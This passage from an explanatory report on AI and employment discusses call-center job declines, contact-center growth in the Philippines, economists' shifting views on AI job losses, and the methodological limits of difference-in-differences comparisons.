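Call centers do some of the work most exposed to AI. In October, *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, reported that the number of call center workers worldwide was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. In Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

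The decline in call center jobs began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, these jobs grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT's release, then stalled or declined while other office jobs kept growing. This comparison resembles a simple difference-in-differences and makes a general slump in office work an unlikely cause, but it doesn't rule out causes specific to call centers, such as customers preferring to use an app.

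Call center workers who moved to other jobs did not usually benefit. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, mostly for less pay. Only 10.8 percent moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher.

Job growth in the Philippines, one of the largest centers of this work, appears to contradict Revelio's findings. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the country's contact centers and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, growing 3.7 percent to 1.68 million. That total includes back-office work as well as calls. The Philippines may also have gained work that rich countries lost. Emma Harrington, one of the economists behind the remote work study, told Fortune that AI makes it easier to trade labor between countries by lowering language barriers.

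AI can also reduce the number of people a call center needs without fully automating anyone's job. The Straits Times cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance helped support staff resolve 15 percent more problems an hour. At that rate, a company could handle the same number of problems with 13 percent fewer people. The worldwide fall of 5.3 percent is smaller, perhaps because many companies have not adopted such tools or because cheaper service attracted more customers.

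### Economists who changed their minds

Casselman reported in *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* that by April many economists were taking the threat to jobs more seriously. They had changed their forecasts more than their reading of the evidence. Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania did not think AI had affected the labor market yet, but said, "I think it's coming."

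Many of them changed their minds because the technology improved. Alex Imas, whose model of falling demand appears earlier, had been skeptical when ChatGPT came out. He was persuaded in late 2024, when OpenAI released a model that could reason step by step, because it was more reliable and could handle many more kinds of problems. Others were persuaded in early 2026 after seeing Claude Code and other agents. Anton Korinek worried that the shock from AI might be permanent, since unemployment insurance and similar programs are meant to help people through temporary ones.

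Martha Gimbel, who runs Yale's Budget Lab, thought the discussion had focused too much on what AI could do. Employers can be slow to adopt new technology; many hospitals, for example, kept paper records for decades after they could have replaced them. In June her group found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in US employment or unemployment. David Autor of MIT called the evidence of job losses "inconclusive" in a discussion that Wladawsky-Berger (2026) summarized in February.

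Slok was the most emphatic skeptic. On 1 June Fortune reported his view that there was "zero evidence" of AI killing jobs and that it was creating them. He attributed young people's difficulties to a labor market with little hiring or firing, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘It’s not going away’*. The payroll records support part of this, since hiring and departures have both fallen since 2022 in exposed and less exposed jobs. But a general slowdown does not easily explain why young people's hiring fell further in exposed occupations. In a paper the following month, Slok and Edlich still found no detectable effect on employment, but they described the workers whose pay had suffered as "a harbinger" of wider change.

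Daron Acemoglu also remained skeptical in June, mainly about claims that AI would greatly raise productivity. Brynjolfsson, who disagrees with him about productivity, was more cautious about what had caused the gap he found, saying, "Whatever it is, it's not going away."

A policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) described AI's effects on jobs so far as more nuanced than an imminent "AI jobs apocalypse," but reported some evidence that AI was reducing demand for young white-collar workers.

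### What these comparisons miss

A comparison between two groups cannot detect harm that affects both equally. In Citrini's scenario, office workers who lose their jobs stop eating out, so restaurants lay off cooks. If employment fell 5 percent in both groups, the difference-in-differences estimate would be zero. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that their method would not attribute a rise in unemployment among all workers to AI.

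The same method can also exaggerate losses. If ten people move from a group of 100 exposed jobs to a group of 100 less exposed jobs, employment falls 10 percent in the first group and rises 10 percent in the second. That is a gap of 20 points, although nobody is out of work. Some of the Stanford gap may reflect young people choosing or finding other kinds of work.

Jobs that are never created are harder to count. The household survey records the last occupation of most unemployed people, but a graduate looking for a first job has none, so researchers can't classify that person as exposed or unexposed. The main Stanford sample could also miss jobs added at AI startups, because it includes only companies that existed throughout the period and has few very small ones. The results were similar, though, when the economists let companies enter and leave the sample.

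*AI and the Two Margins of Work*, a November 2026 paper, argues that job losses show up before job creation. In one comparison, a group of industries gained more jobs at newly opened workplaces than the rest did. The difference was 5.69 percent of 2019 employment, with a standard error of 5.72, so the true difference could be large, zero or negative. It is therefore too early to say whether new workplaces are making up for the jobs that established ones no longer offer.

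All of these studies also describe older AI than employers can buy now. Edlich and Slok's data end in 2025, and the payroll records end in June 2026. Eloundou and colleagues' scores reflect what language models could do in early 2023, so a task that AI couldn't do then still counts as unexposed even if an agent can do it today. Employers need time to change their hiring after a new model comes out, so the effects of the models released this autumn may not appear in payroll records until well into 2027.
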